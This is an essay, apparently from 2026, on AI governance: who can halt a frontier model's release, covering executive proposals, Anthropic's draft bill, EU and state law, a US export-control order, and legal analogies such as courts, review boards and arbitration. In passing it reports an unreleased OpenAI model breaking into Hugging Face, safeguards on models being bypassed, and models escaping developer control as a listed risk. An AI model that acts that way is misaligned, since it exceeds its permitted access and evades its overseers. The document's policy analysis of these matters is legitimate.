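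Altman has come close to accepting the basic point. To Vima's *Φόρος στα ρομπότ και «τέλος» στον καπιταλισμό* (2026) reports that he said in April that no one person should make decisions that will affect everyone. Yet his own approval can still be enough to launch a model at OpenAI.

### What Toner, Amodei and Altman propose

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants neither industry nor government to have full control. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she called for an agency with enough technical skill to examine what companies are building and how they test it. She would add outside audits and legal liability, so that safety doesn't depend on how much the public trusts the people in charge.

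Toner would also stop using public release as the main checkpoint. Companies want to launch quickly, so they will push to keep any pre-release test or approval short. Instead, she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company about once a quarter. This seems right, since a regulator that ruled only on releases would have had no authority over the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

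Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), argues that how likely people are to lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei adds that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this passage with approval.

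He proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. Evaluators would work inside each company with nearly as much access as employees. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without adequate safeguards.

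The government's power to block would cover internal training and use as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative process, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the same five principles. An agency could use the thresholds before a disaster was imminent. These powers would go further than the SSC's known powers, which may not extend to training runs.

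Anthropic says it already does some of this voluntarily. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. The developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic alone knows both dates and decides when the work is good enough. He believes the delay is real, but his complaint fairly states the fourth view, because people outside the company who depend on the delay have no part in deciding when it ends.

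Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wants limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they passed each capability threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

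These would be standards shared between companies. The detailed summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* mentions no public body to decide whether a company had met them. In September, Altman had welcomed a federal framework but argued that companies needn't wait for legislation. He thought the clearest need for government was in international coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. So both chief executives accept that someone should be able to stop them, but only Amodei clearly gives that power to the state.

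Some legislators think even Amodei's plan leaves too much to case-by-case judgement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Congress would make the final decision in advance, though somebody would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

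### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Amodei's essay leaves the details of the administrative process open. Anthropic had been more specific in a draft federal bill that it circulated privately among legislators, and which *Politico* obtained in October 2026. The accounts in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describe this procedure:

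1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess each developer periodically. The developer may pay them, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department can't stop the model itself. The Commerce Secretary must personally approve a detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington, DC.
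4. The government must show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The government must also explain how and when the harm could happen, and prove that no milder measure would work.
5. The judge decides the case afresh, without deferring to the department. An order to stop lapses after 45 days, and to renew it the government must prove its whole case again.

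Other federal agencies couldn't halt a model on their own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The judge's role would be unusually large. American courts normally accept a regulator's findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them. Under the draft, a judge with no special knowledge of AI would have to weigh the test results herself, and many of the people able to explain them work for the developers.

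The 45-day limit may matter even more. Because the law would reopen the stop each time the limit ran out, the government would have to win nine times to keep a model off the market for a year. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning each time, and the results were independent, it would have a 39 per cent chance of winning all nine (0.9 to the ninth power).

Wiblin's main objection is that the bill gives only one official and one court the power to stop a disaster. He doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. The draft also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose. That clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under the draft, but he sees little reason to include the clause except to take that power away. As a simple fix, he suggests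 letting state attorneys general apply to the same court.

Anthropic's spokesperson told the AFP news agency that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In the same report Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it went further than anything other leading developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their bill would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

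Wiblin himself offers the best defence of the draft. Officials hostile to Anthropic might use a broad power to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring research that was actually dangerous. A judge and a demanding standard of proof would make that much harder. But this argument supports judicial review more than a single applicant or a 45-day limit, and it gives no reason to weaken the states.

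After strong criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. When Wiblin recorded his criticism, the proposed changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.

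Amodei's November essay would give states more room. He wants federal law to be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That fits Anthropic's June position that states should keep full authority to legislate in the absence of a strong federal law, but it is hard to reconcile with the October draft. "Most areas" leaves room for exceptions, and the dispute is about whether the power to stop a model will be one of them.

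Other proposals make a similar trade. A June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits by licensed auditors every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes.

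### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission has the broadest powers designed for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. If a developer offers commitments during talks about such a risk, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

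A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $900 million. Suppose, as before, that holding back the hacking model costs OpenAI $400 million. The threat of the maximum fine would be enough to outweigh that loss if OpenAI thought it had at least a 44 per cent chance of paying it. But the power to withdraw a model applies to models on the European market, so it wouldn't obviously cover a training run in California or a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

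California's and New York's laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the final law does not. Neither state gives officials a general power to stop a release, and a $1 million penalty would hardly affect a decision worth $400 million.

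Illinois added safety audits, and in October California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Toner regards the three states' laws as a good first step. They may help most by making it harder for a company to hide that it ignored its own committee.

### The White House Accord

Donald Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to an independent outside auditor and an independent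 board committee, which would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The committee's listed tasks don't include stopping a release. OpenAI's SSC can already do that, so OpenAI's commitments under the Accord are weaker than those in its agreement with California. The Accord could change more at Meta, where the same two officials approve models and receive complaints about them. But it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, which is the opposite of the fourth view.

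Crowell & Moring also warn that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A statute could remove that danger, because companies that follow the same law don't need to make agreements with each other.

### The order of June 2026

The United States had already tried something much stronger. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios reported that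 the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a competitor, had apparently found it, and Amazon reported it to the government. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company objected that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

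Export controls were a poor fit for the concern because they exist to keep technology from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using the same technique. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from much of the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic was less likely to get a prompt hearing than a company usually is when it challenges a regulator.

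Many security specialists disagreed with the order. Dozens of executives signed a letter calling the disputed capability normal in any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). He pointed out that defenders had also lost access to the models.

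The complaint of partisanship predates the June order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, claiming retaliation for protected speech and a lack of due process, as Raul (2026) describes in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Two days after the June order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever".

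Officials instead claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and hadn't taken the matter seriously, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security. Without published reasons, outsiders can't check a denial of bias.

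Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

This episode is strong evidence that a government can make a company stop, since Anthropic shut down two major products the same evening while saying publicly that the decision was wrong. Few private committees could expect such compliance. But the episode does little to show that state orders are legitimate, because the government used a law made for another purpose, gave few reasons and withdrew the order within three weeks. In Weber's terms, a claim to legality works best when people can see which rule the official applied. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a government power to block dangerous models based on tests by qualified third parties, so he could consistently object to an order issued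 without such tests.

The draft bill wouldn't necessarily prevent a repeat. A few known software flaws would almost certainly not meet its standard for an imminent catastrophe. But as Wiblin observes, the White House would keep existing tools such as export controls. An administration that expected to lose in court could use the less accountable method again.

### What happens to internal review

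A state power to block models couldn't replace internal review in most disputes. Officials usually learn about a model from the company, and in June they acted on a tip from a competitor. Officials also need much stronger evidence than a committee does. The SSC could reasonably hold back the hacking model because one patient tester had broken its safeguards, but under the draft bill the Commerce Secretary would have to explain how and when a catastrophe might follow.

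The state could still give internal rulings more force. If OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards inadequate and Altman launches anyway, the group's written finding would be the best evidence a regulator could take to court. Legislators could go further and make such findings binding.

Companies may respond by writing less down, or by writing documents to suit the regulator. thezvi complains that Anthropic produced one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Inspectors who talk to staff and attend meetings would notice a gap between stated and real policy more easily than officials who only read reports.

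Executives might also use official clearance against their own committee, by arguing that a model the government has approved must be safe enough. Amodei sensibly argues that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Similarly, a statute could require the regulator's approval for a launch and still leave the company's committee free to refuse.

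Suppose the committee and the regulator each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent and either could block a launch, only 4 per cent of dangerous models would get through, but 19 per cent of safe ones would be held up. In practice both would rely on many of the same company tests and tend to make the same mistakes, so more than 4 per cent of dangerous models would get through. A regulator that ran its own tests would add much more protection than one that only read the committee's file.

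## How a private company differs from a court

Companies already settle a huge number of disputes. Van Loo (2016), in *The Corporation as Courthouse*, pointed out that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, while company departments such as Apple's customer service handle hundreds of millions a year. Van Loo (2021), in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure*, extended the argument to disputes that a platform decides between other parties, where losing may force a small business to close. For example, Google decides whether an allegedly defamatory page stays in its search results, and Amazon decides whether a merchant sold a counterfeit.

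Most of these decisions hold, but mainly because the loser is weak. A customer who is denied a $60 refund can post a bad review but will rarely sue. In the dispute over OpenAI's hacking model, the loser could be Altman, who has lawyers, influence over appointments and a large say in the company's rules. Unlike a customer service department, a safety committee has to bind the most powerful people in the company. Courts routinely bind powerful people, so the practical question is how closely a company can copy a court.

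### A court, a committee and an outside board

The table compares an American federal court with OpenAI's SSC and Meta's Oversight Board.

| | Federal court | OpenAI's SSC | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it and can abolish it | The Constitution requires a Supreme Court; Congress creates the lower courts and can abolish them | The foundation's board, which has promised California that the committee will keep its power to halt releases | Meta, through a trust that it set up and funds |
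| Who appoints and removes members | The president appoints with the Senate's consent; only Congress can remove, by impeachment | The foundation's board | Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose other members; trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not for how they ruled |
| Who pays | Congress, which may not cut a sitting judge's salary | OpenAI | Meta, through the trust |
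| Who may bring a case | Anyone with a concrete injury that the court could remedy | Nobody has a published right to | Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta |
| Public hearings and reasons | Usually both | Usually neither | Private deliberation, published reasons |
| Precedent | Lower courts must follow higher ones | No published rulings to follow | Persuasive, not binding |
| Who enforces | Marshals, and judges through fines or jail for contempt | The foundation, and perhaps two state attorneys general | Nobody; Meta has promised to comply |
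| Can the losing side leave? | It can appeal, but the judgment follows it | OpenAI needs California's consent to end the agreement, but the foundation can change the committee's members | Meta could stop paying after 2028 |

Some of these contrasts are smaller than they look. In 1802 Congress abolished courts that the previous Congress had created a year earlier, eliminating sixteen judgeships. Companies can also leave a court they dislike. After a Delaware judge voided Elon Musk's pay package in January 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas. But the move applied only to future disputes, and Tesla still had to win an appeal in Delaware to get the package back. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, could replace the SSC's members while they were still considering a model, which would affect that pending case.

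Unlike a court, the SSC sets no precedent. If it holds back one model because the model's monitors were too slow, the next product team can argue the same point as if nobody had decided it. Yoshino and Lemos recommend publishing decisions partly because this creates precedent and lets outsiders criticise the reasoning. A committee could create precedent inside the company by circulating a short account of every ruling. The rulings would age quickly, though, since a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be useless for this year's.

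### Judge, rule-maker and party

In 1606 the College of Physicians in London fined Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and later had him jailed. The college wrote the licensing rules, its officers judged the case, and it kept half of any fine. When Bonham sued for false imprisonment, Chief Justice Edward Coke ruled in 1610 that the officers could not be both judges and parties in the same case.

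OpenAI resembles the college in that it wants the revenue from the hacking model, writes the thresholds the model has to meet, and employs the people who apply them. A government also writes laws and then appears before its own courts, but its legislators, prosecutors and judges don't all answer to the same person. Van Loo proposes legally requiring the largest platforms to separate at least one of their rule-making, executive and judicial powers from the others. Congress already imposes procedures on financial companies. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 requires a card company to acknowledge a customer's billing complaint within 30 days and resolve it within 90.

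For an AI company, the most useful separation would probably be between managing products and setting thresholds. The company could give the committee a veto over any change that loosens a threshold. A weaker safeguard would be to judge each model by the rules in force when its review began. The SSC needs this protection less than most committees because it can halt even a release that meets the thresholds, but the SAG has no such power.

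### Evidence that the company holds

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, including ones that help its opponent. If a company deliberately destroys emails to keep them out of a trial, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the emails would have hurt the company's case. The SSC can demand reports, but people who work for Altman write them, a dependence that Caputo criticised.

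A committee can adopt the judge's presumption about missing records. If the logs from the two-hour test attack on the hacking model were missing, the committee could assume that the monitors failed throughout unless the product team proved otherwise. This would give the product team a strong reason to keep good records. It would not help with a test that nobody thought to run, so outside evaluators with access to the model itself matter more than a right to see files.

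### Forecasts made in a hurry

A trial court mostly decides what has already happened, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have to judge, perhaps within a week, what people might do with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

Judges make forecasts when they decide whether a defendant is likely to flee before trial or whether a merger may substantially lessen competition. In urgent cases, they can also issue a temporary restraining order, which can stop a demolition the same day and normally lasts up to 14 days while both sides prepare for a full hearing. A safety committee could use a similar hold, perhaps by letting a single member freeze a launch on little evidence, as long as the full committee had to hear the case within two weeks.

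Forecasts create a harder problem because staff can seldom find out whether the committee was right. If the committee blocks the hacking model, nobody will know whether criminals would have used it against a hospital. Approvals are only a little easier to check. Suppose a committee believes that each launch it approves carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the true figure is 5 per cent. Ten launches would still have about a 60 per cent chance of passing without disaster (0.95^10), compared with about 90 per cent if the committee were right (0.99^10). Staff can therefore learn very little about the committee's judgement from a clean record over several years. Courts can't prove most of their verdicts correct either, but they decide so many cases that confessions and new evidence expose some of their mistakes.

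### Nobody to speak for the people at risk

The hospital patient whom an attacker might harm can't bring a case before the SSC, and she would struggle in federal court too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because the harm was not "certainly impending". A patient who feared an attack with an unreleased model would face the same objection. Courts leave such risks mostly to legislators and regulators, so a company that copied a court exactly would still give her no way to bring a case.

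Yoshino and Lemos mention that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a statement of the principles the model should follow, lacks any means of enforcement and doesn't recognise users' rights.

The American court that approves secret surveillance offers a partial remedy. For decades it heard only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have had to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless they find that this would be inappropriate. The lawyer has security clearance and can argue against the government. An AI committee could pay someone to argue the patient's side in every major review, with access to the same test results as the product team. The advocate couldn't appeal to anyone, but the committee would at least hear from someone whose job was to argue the objection well.

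### The hospital board that officials cannot overrule

Hospitals and universities in the United States have had in-house bodies with binding powers for decades. One such body, the institutional review board (IRB), examines research on human beings before it starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, institutional officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't.

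If the same rule governed the SSC, Altman could still cancel a launch that the committee had cleared, but he could not go ahead with one that it had refused or never considered. Under OpenAI's published procedure, by contrast, the model ships unless somebody intervenes. The rule would also make refusals much harder to reverse than approvals, which suits safety disputes.

An institutional review board (IRB) is not very independent. The institution usually chooses the members, and many of them are colleagues of the researchers whose work they review. The regulations require at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one who isn't a scientist, but they don't protect members from removal. The board must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. The broader rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* also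 allow a board to suspend research it has already approved.

The rule has force because the government backs it. According to guidance from HHS, the federal health department, an institution that wants the department's support for non-exempt research on people must hold an approved written assurance and certify that a board has reviewed and approved the study. Regulators used this leverage in July 2001, when they suspended nearly all federally funded research on human subjects at Johns Hopkins University for several days after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study there. The university's board had approved the study, so the suspension penalized careless review, not defiance of a refusal.

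AI companies don't depend on research grants, but they could still be held to such a rule. The eCFR's *Review by institution* sets out the same rule for research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, including trials that drug companies pay for themselves. A company that ignores its review board may be unable to use the results to get the drug approved. Congress could similarly require a safety committee's consent before AI companies could get something they need, such as permission to sell to the government.

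Other differences are more troubling. An IRB protects the people who take part in a study, most of whom have consented to it. Under the regulations, the risks it considers should not include the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. Those effects are much closer to what the SSC has to judge. Most hospitals can do without any single study, while a developer's next model may account for most of its growth. The long record of hospitals obeying their boards is therefore weak evidence of how a company would react to a refusal that cost it billions.

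Researchers can also look for a review board that will approve their study. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, disclosed that it had made up a surgical gel, a company to produce it and a trial to test it. Two boards rejected the trial as unsafe, but a third, run by a firm called Coast IRB, approved it. If a law let AI companies hire any review committee they liked, some firm would presumably offer quick, lenient reviews.

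### What the steelworkers won

In January 1957, eleven workers at Enterprise Wheel & Car walked out because the company had fired a colleague. Their union official told them to go back at once, but the company refused to take them back. The union's contract sent disputes to an arbitrator, whose decision would be "final and binding on the parties", but the company refused to arbitrate until a court ordered it to. The arbitrator found that the men deserved at most a ten-day suspension and told the company to reinstate them with back pay. The company refused to comply with the decision.

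The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the union in *United Steelworkers of America v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.* (1960). Justice William Douglas wrote that courts should not review the merits of an arbitrator's award. If judges could overrule every reading of the contract they disagreed with, an award "would almost never be final", despite the contract's promise that it would be. The company had bargained for the arbitrator's interpretation, so it had to accept it. But an arbitrator may only interpret the agreement and must not impose "his own brand of industrial justice". Courts will not enforce an award that clearly doesn't rest on the agreement.

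Justice Charles Whittaker dissented because the contract had expired in April 1957 and he could find nothing in it that allowed back pay after that date. His reading is at least as natural as the arbitrator's, but the majority still enforced the award. The case is an example of treating a ruling as final even when a good lawyer thinks it is wrong.

*United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned how far an arbitrator's authority extends. A barge company had cut its maintenance crew from 42 workers to 23, partly by giving their work to contractors. Its labor agreement excluded matters that were "strictly a function of management" from arbitration, and the company argued that this covered contracting out. The Court sent the dispute to arbitration, holding that judges should resolve doubts about whether an arbitration clause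 covers a dispute in favour of coverage. The same presumption would help a safety committee. A product lead who called her launch a "research preview" would have to show that the committee clearly had no authority over previews.

Boone (2018), in *Steelworkers Trilogy*, recounts that courts traditionally refused to enforce promises to arbitrate future disputes. The share of union contracts that provided for arbitration rose from under 10 per cent in the early 1930s to 89 per cent by 1952. Wartime labour policy spread the practice, and Congress gave federal courts the power to enforce union contracts in 1947. Two union lawyers, Arthur Goldberg and David Feller, then planned a series of cases to make courts enforce arbitration without deciding the underlying disputes.

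Employers accepted arbitration because unions promised in return not to strike while the contract lasted. That promise was valuable in the 1950s, when about a third of American workers belonged to a union and there were an average of 352 major strikes a year. Boone, who spent most of his career representing unions, admits that arbitration often falls short of the ideal. He also discusses scholars who think it weakened workers by taking away their best weapon, the strike.

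An AI company's safety staff have no comparable bargain. They can resign or refuse to work on a launch, but they haven't promised to stay in return for binding review, and no union will sue if management ignores the result. The SSC also differs from the arbitrator in *Warrior and Gulf*, whom both sides had to accept. A company could move closer to that model by letting its safety and product teams jointly choose a neutral chair for each dispute.

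Even with a determined union, enforcement was slow. Almost three and a half years passed between the dismissals at Enterprise Wheel and the Supreme Court's decision, and an arbitrator still had to work out the back pay. Arbitrators also complain that courts do not always follow the rule. *Judicial review*, an account published by the arbitrators' professional academy, finds that courts frequently reinterpret the contract while claiming only to check that the award rests on it.

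### Awards between businesses

Commercial arbitration has a firmer legal basis. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a company that wins an award can ask a court to confirm it, and the confirmed award is as enforceable as a judgment. The court may set the award aside if a party obtained it by fraud, or if an arbitrator was plainly biased, refused to hear important evidence or exceeded their powers. There are a few similar grounds, but a mistake about the facts isn't one of them. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add grounds by contract.

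In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Warrior and Gulf* opinion, Justice Douglas described commercial arbitration as a substitute for a lawsuit between parties whose relationship has broken down, and labour arbitration as a substitute for strikes when the parties have to go on working together. OpenAI's teams also have to go on working together, but its foundation and commercial company could use the law of commercial arbitration. Their contract over the SSC's powers could send any disagreement to an outside arbitrator. This need not be slow, since under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce an emergency arbitrator should normally give an order within 15 days of receiving the file.

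An arbitration award protects only the parties, and they can agree to ignore it. If an arbitrator forbids the launch and the foundation later decides not to insist, the model ships and no court gets involved. This is harmless in a dispute between two firms over a shipment of steel, but it matters a great deal when the two sides share most of their directors and the people at risk have no part in the contract. By contrast, a hospital and its researchers can't agree to set aside a review board's refusal, because the duty to respect it comes from the government.

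### When judges test a company's own committee

In 1975 William Maldonado, a shareholder in Zapata Corporation, sued ten of its directors on the company's behalf. He claimed that they had brought forward the date for exercising their stock options to save themselves tax at the company's expense. Four years later the board appointed two new directors as a committee to decide whether the suit should continue. The board declared that the committee's decision would be final, not subject to the board's review, and binding on the company. The committee recommended dropping the case for reasons including its cost, the bad publicity and the strain on senior managers.

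In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board could delegate to a committee the power to seek dismissal of a lawsuit, but it refused to accept the committee's conclusion without review. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Issues Reminder Regarding Utility of Properly Formed SLCs* (2021) quotes the court's concern that directors judging other directors may feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" sympathy. The court set a two-step test. The company must first prove that its committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. If it does, the judge may still apply her own business judgment before ending the suit.

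*Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a case note written soon afterwards, supported the scrutiny but cautioned that the second step might go too far, because it would let courts rather than boards decide what is best for a company. It suggested instead that the board should have to prove its decision was reasonable.

Eminent people can fail the first step. In 2003 a Delaware judge refused to defer to two Stanford professors who had cleared Oracle directors, because those directors included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. A professor on an AI safety committee whose laboratory relied on the company for money or computing time might fail the same test.

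Courts are more forgiving in other cases. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation* (2024) concerned a used-car company's sale of shares during the pandemic. Both members of the company's committee had been on the board that approved the sale. Management had suggested their lawyers, and one member had described the work as a part-time responsibility with no staff. But over seven months they and their advisers interviewed 16 witnesses and reviewed over 100,000 pages, and the committee produced a 170-page report. The judge found the members independent and dismissed the suit.

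A court has also dealt with a company that appointed a second committee to undo the work of the first. A special committee at WeWork sued SoftBank, the company's largest investor, for abandoning a promise to buy up to $3 billion of shares. The board then set up a new committee, which tried to withdraw the suit. Morris James, a law firm, reports that the court applied the *Zapata* test in December 2020 and refused to let the new committee end the case. According to Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board*, the judge found significant errors in the new committee's report. OpenAI's foundation could try the same thing by replacing SSC members who had halted a launch, but the WeWork decision suggests that a judge needn't accept the replacements' ruling without examining it.

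However, the *Zapata* test is meant for committees that ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf. If the SSC approved the hacking model and shareholders sued over the damage, the judge would normally use a far more lenient standard, and the damage would already have happened. The test's second step would also work poorly for safety decisions, since few judges would want to decide for themselves whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

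The first step of the *Zapata* test would work well for a regulator, who could ask who the committee's members were, what they had read and how long they had spent on the decision. The *Zapata* judges were worried about committees that excused their colleagues, so it would make sense to apply the test to approvals. A committee that blocks its own company's best product is much less likely to be favouring colleagues.

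### A law that would make a refusal stick

No single difference between a company and a court seems to rule out treating a review body's decisions as final. The company can set its thresholds in advance, count missing evidence against itself and pay an advocate to represent outsiders. But it can also abandon any of these reforms when it becomes expensive, and the people at risk couldn't object. Preventing this would require an obligation that the company can't waive.

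A legislature could create one by adapting the research rule. The statute would forbid any officer of a large developer to release a model, or use it widely inside the company, without its safety committee's recorded approval. Management could still refuse what the committee approved. The committee's own refusal would stand until the company produced new evidence, and a company that changed committees would have to tell the new one about every earlier refusal. A regulator would use the first part of the *Zapata* test to decide whether a committee was independent enough to approve anything. Van Loo reached a similar conclusion about consumer disputes, expecting more from agencies that supervise companies' own procedures than from the courts.

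Such a law would be much less intrusive than a government licence for each model, because officials would check the committee and leave the judgement about the model to its members. Relying on the members' judgement is also the law's main weakness, because once refusals were binding, the company would have more reason to choose members who rarely refused. The regulator could require some members to come from outside the company and protect all members from dismissal, but it would struggle to detect a committee that was too ready to agree with the company.

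The law would also face a challenge in court. Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, has argued for two decades that the research rules unconstitutionally require people to get a licence before they speak, and a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could make the same argument. A second objection, based on *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), is weaker. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages for their competitors, but a safety committee would bind only its own company.

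OpenAI and its foundation could put most of these terms into their contract without waiting for a legislature. This would make disputes about the committee's authority easier to resolve, but the foundation would still decide whether to enforce the terms. The most informative test would be a committee's refusal to approve a model's release that cost the company billions of dollars, under a law that neither its managers nor its directors could waive. If the company held the model back and did not change the committee's membership, a private body would have bound its own company much as a court binds a litigant.

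## When boards ruled against their own companies

No such law covers AI companies yet, so the evidence must come from bodies that opposed their own companies with less authority. Five cases are documented well enough to compare. Four come from the technology industry: the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, the AI ethics board of the Taser maker Axon, and an advisory council at Google. The fifth is the independent board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which had a contractual right to overrule the company's owner on some matters.

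### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 the directors of a non-profit had full control of OpenAI's commercial arm and chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), quotes the notice that every investor received, which put the mission ahead of profit and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Yet the board's legal power was not enough to make its decisions final.

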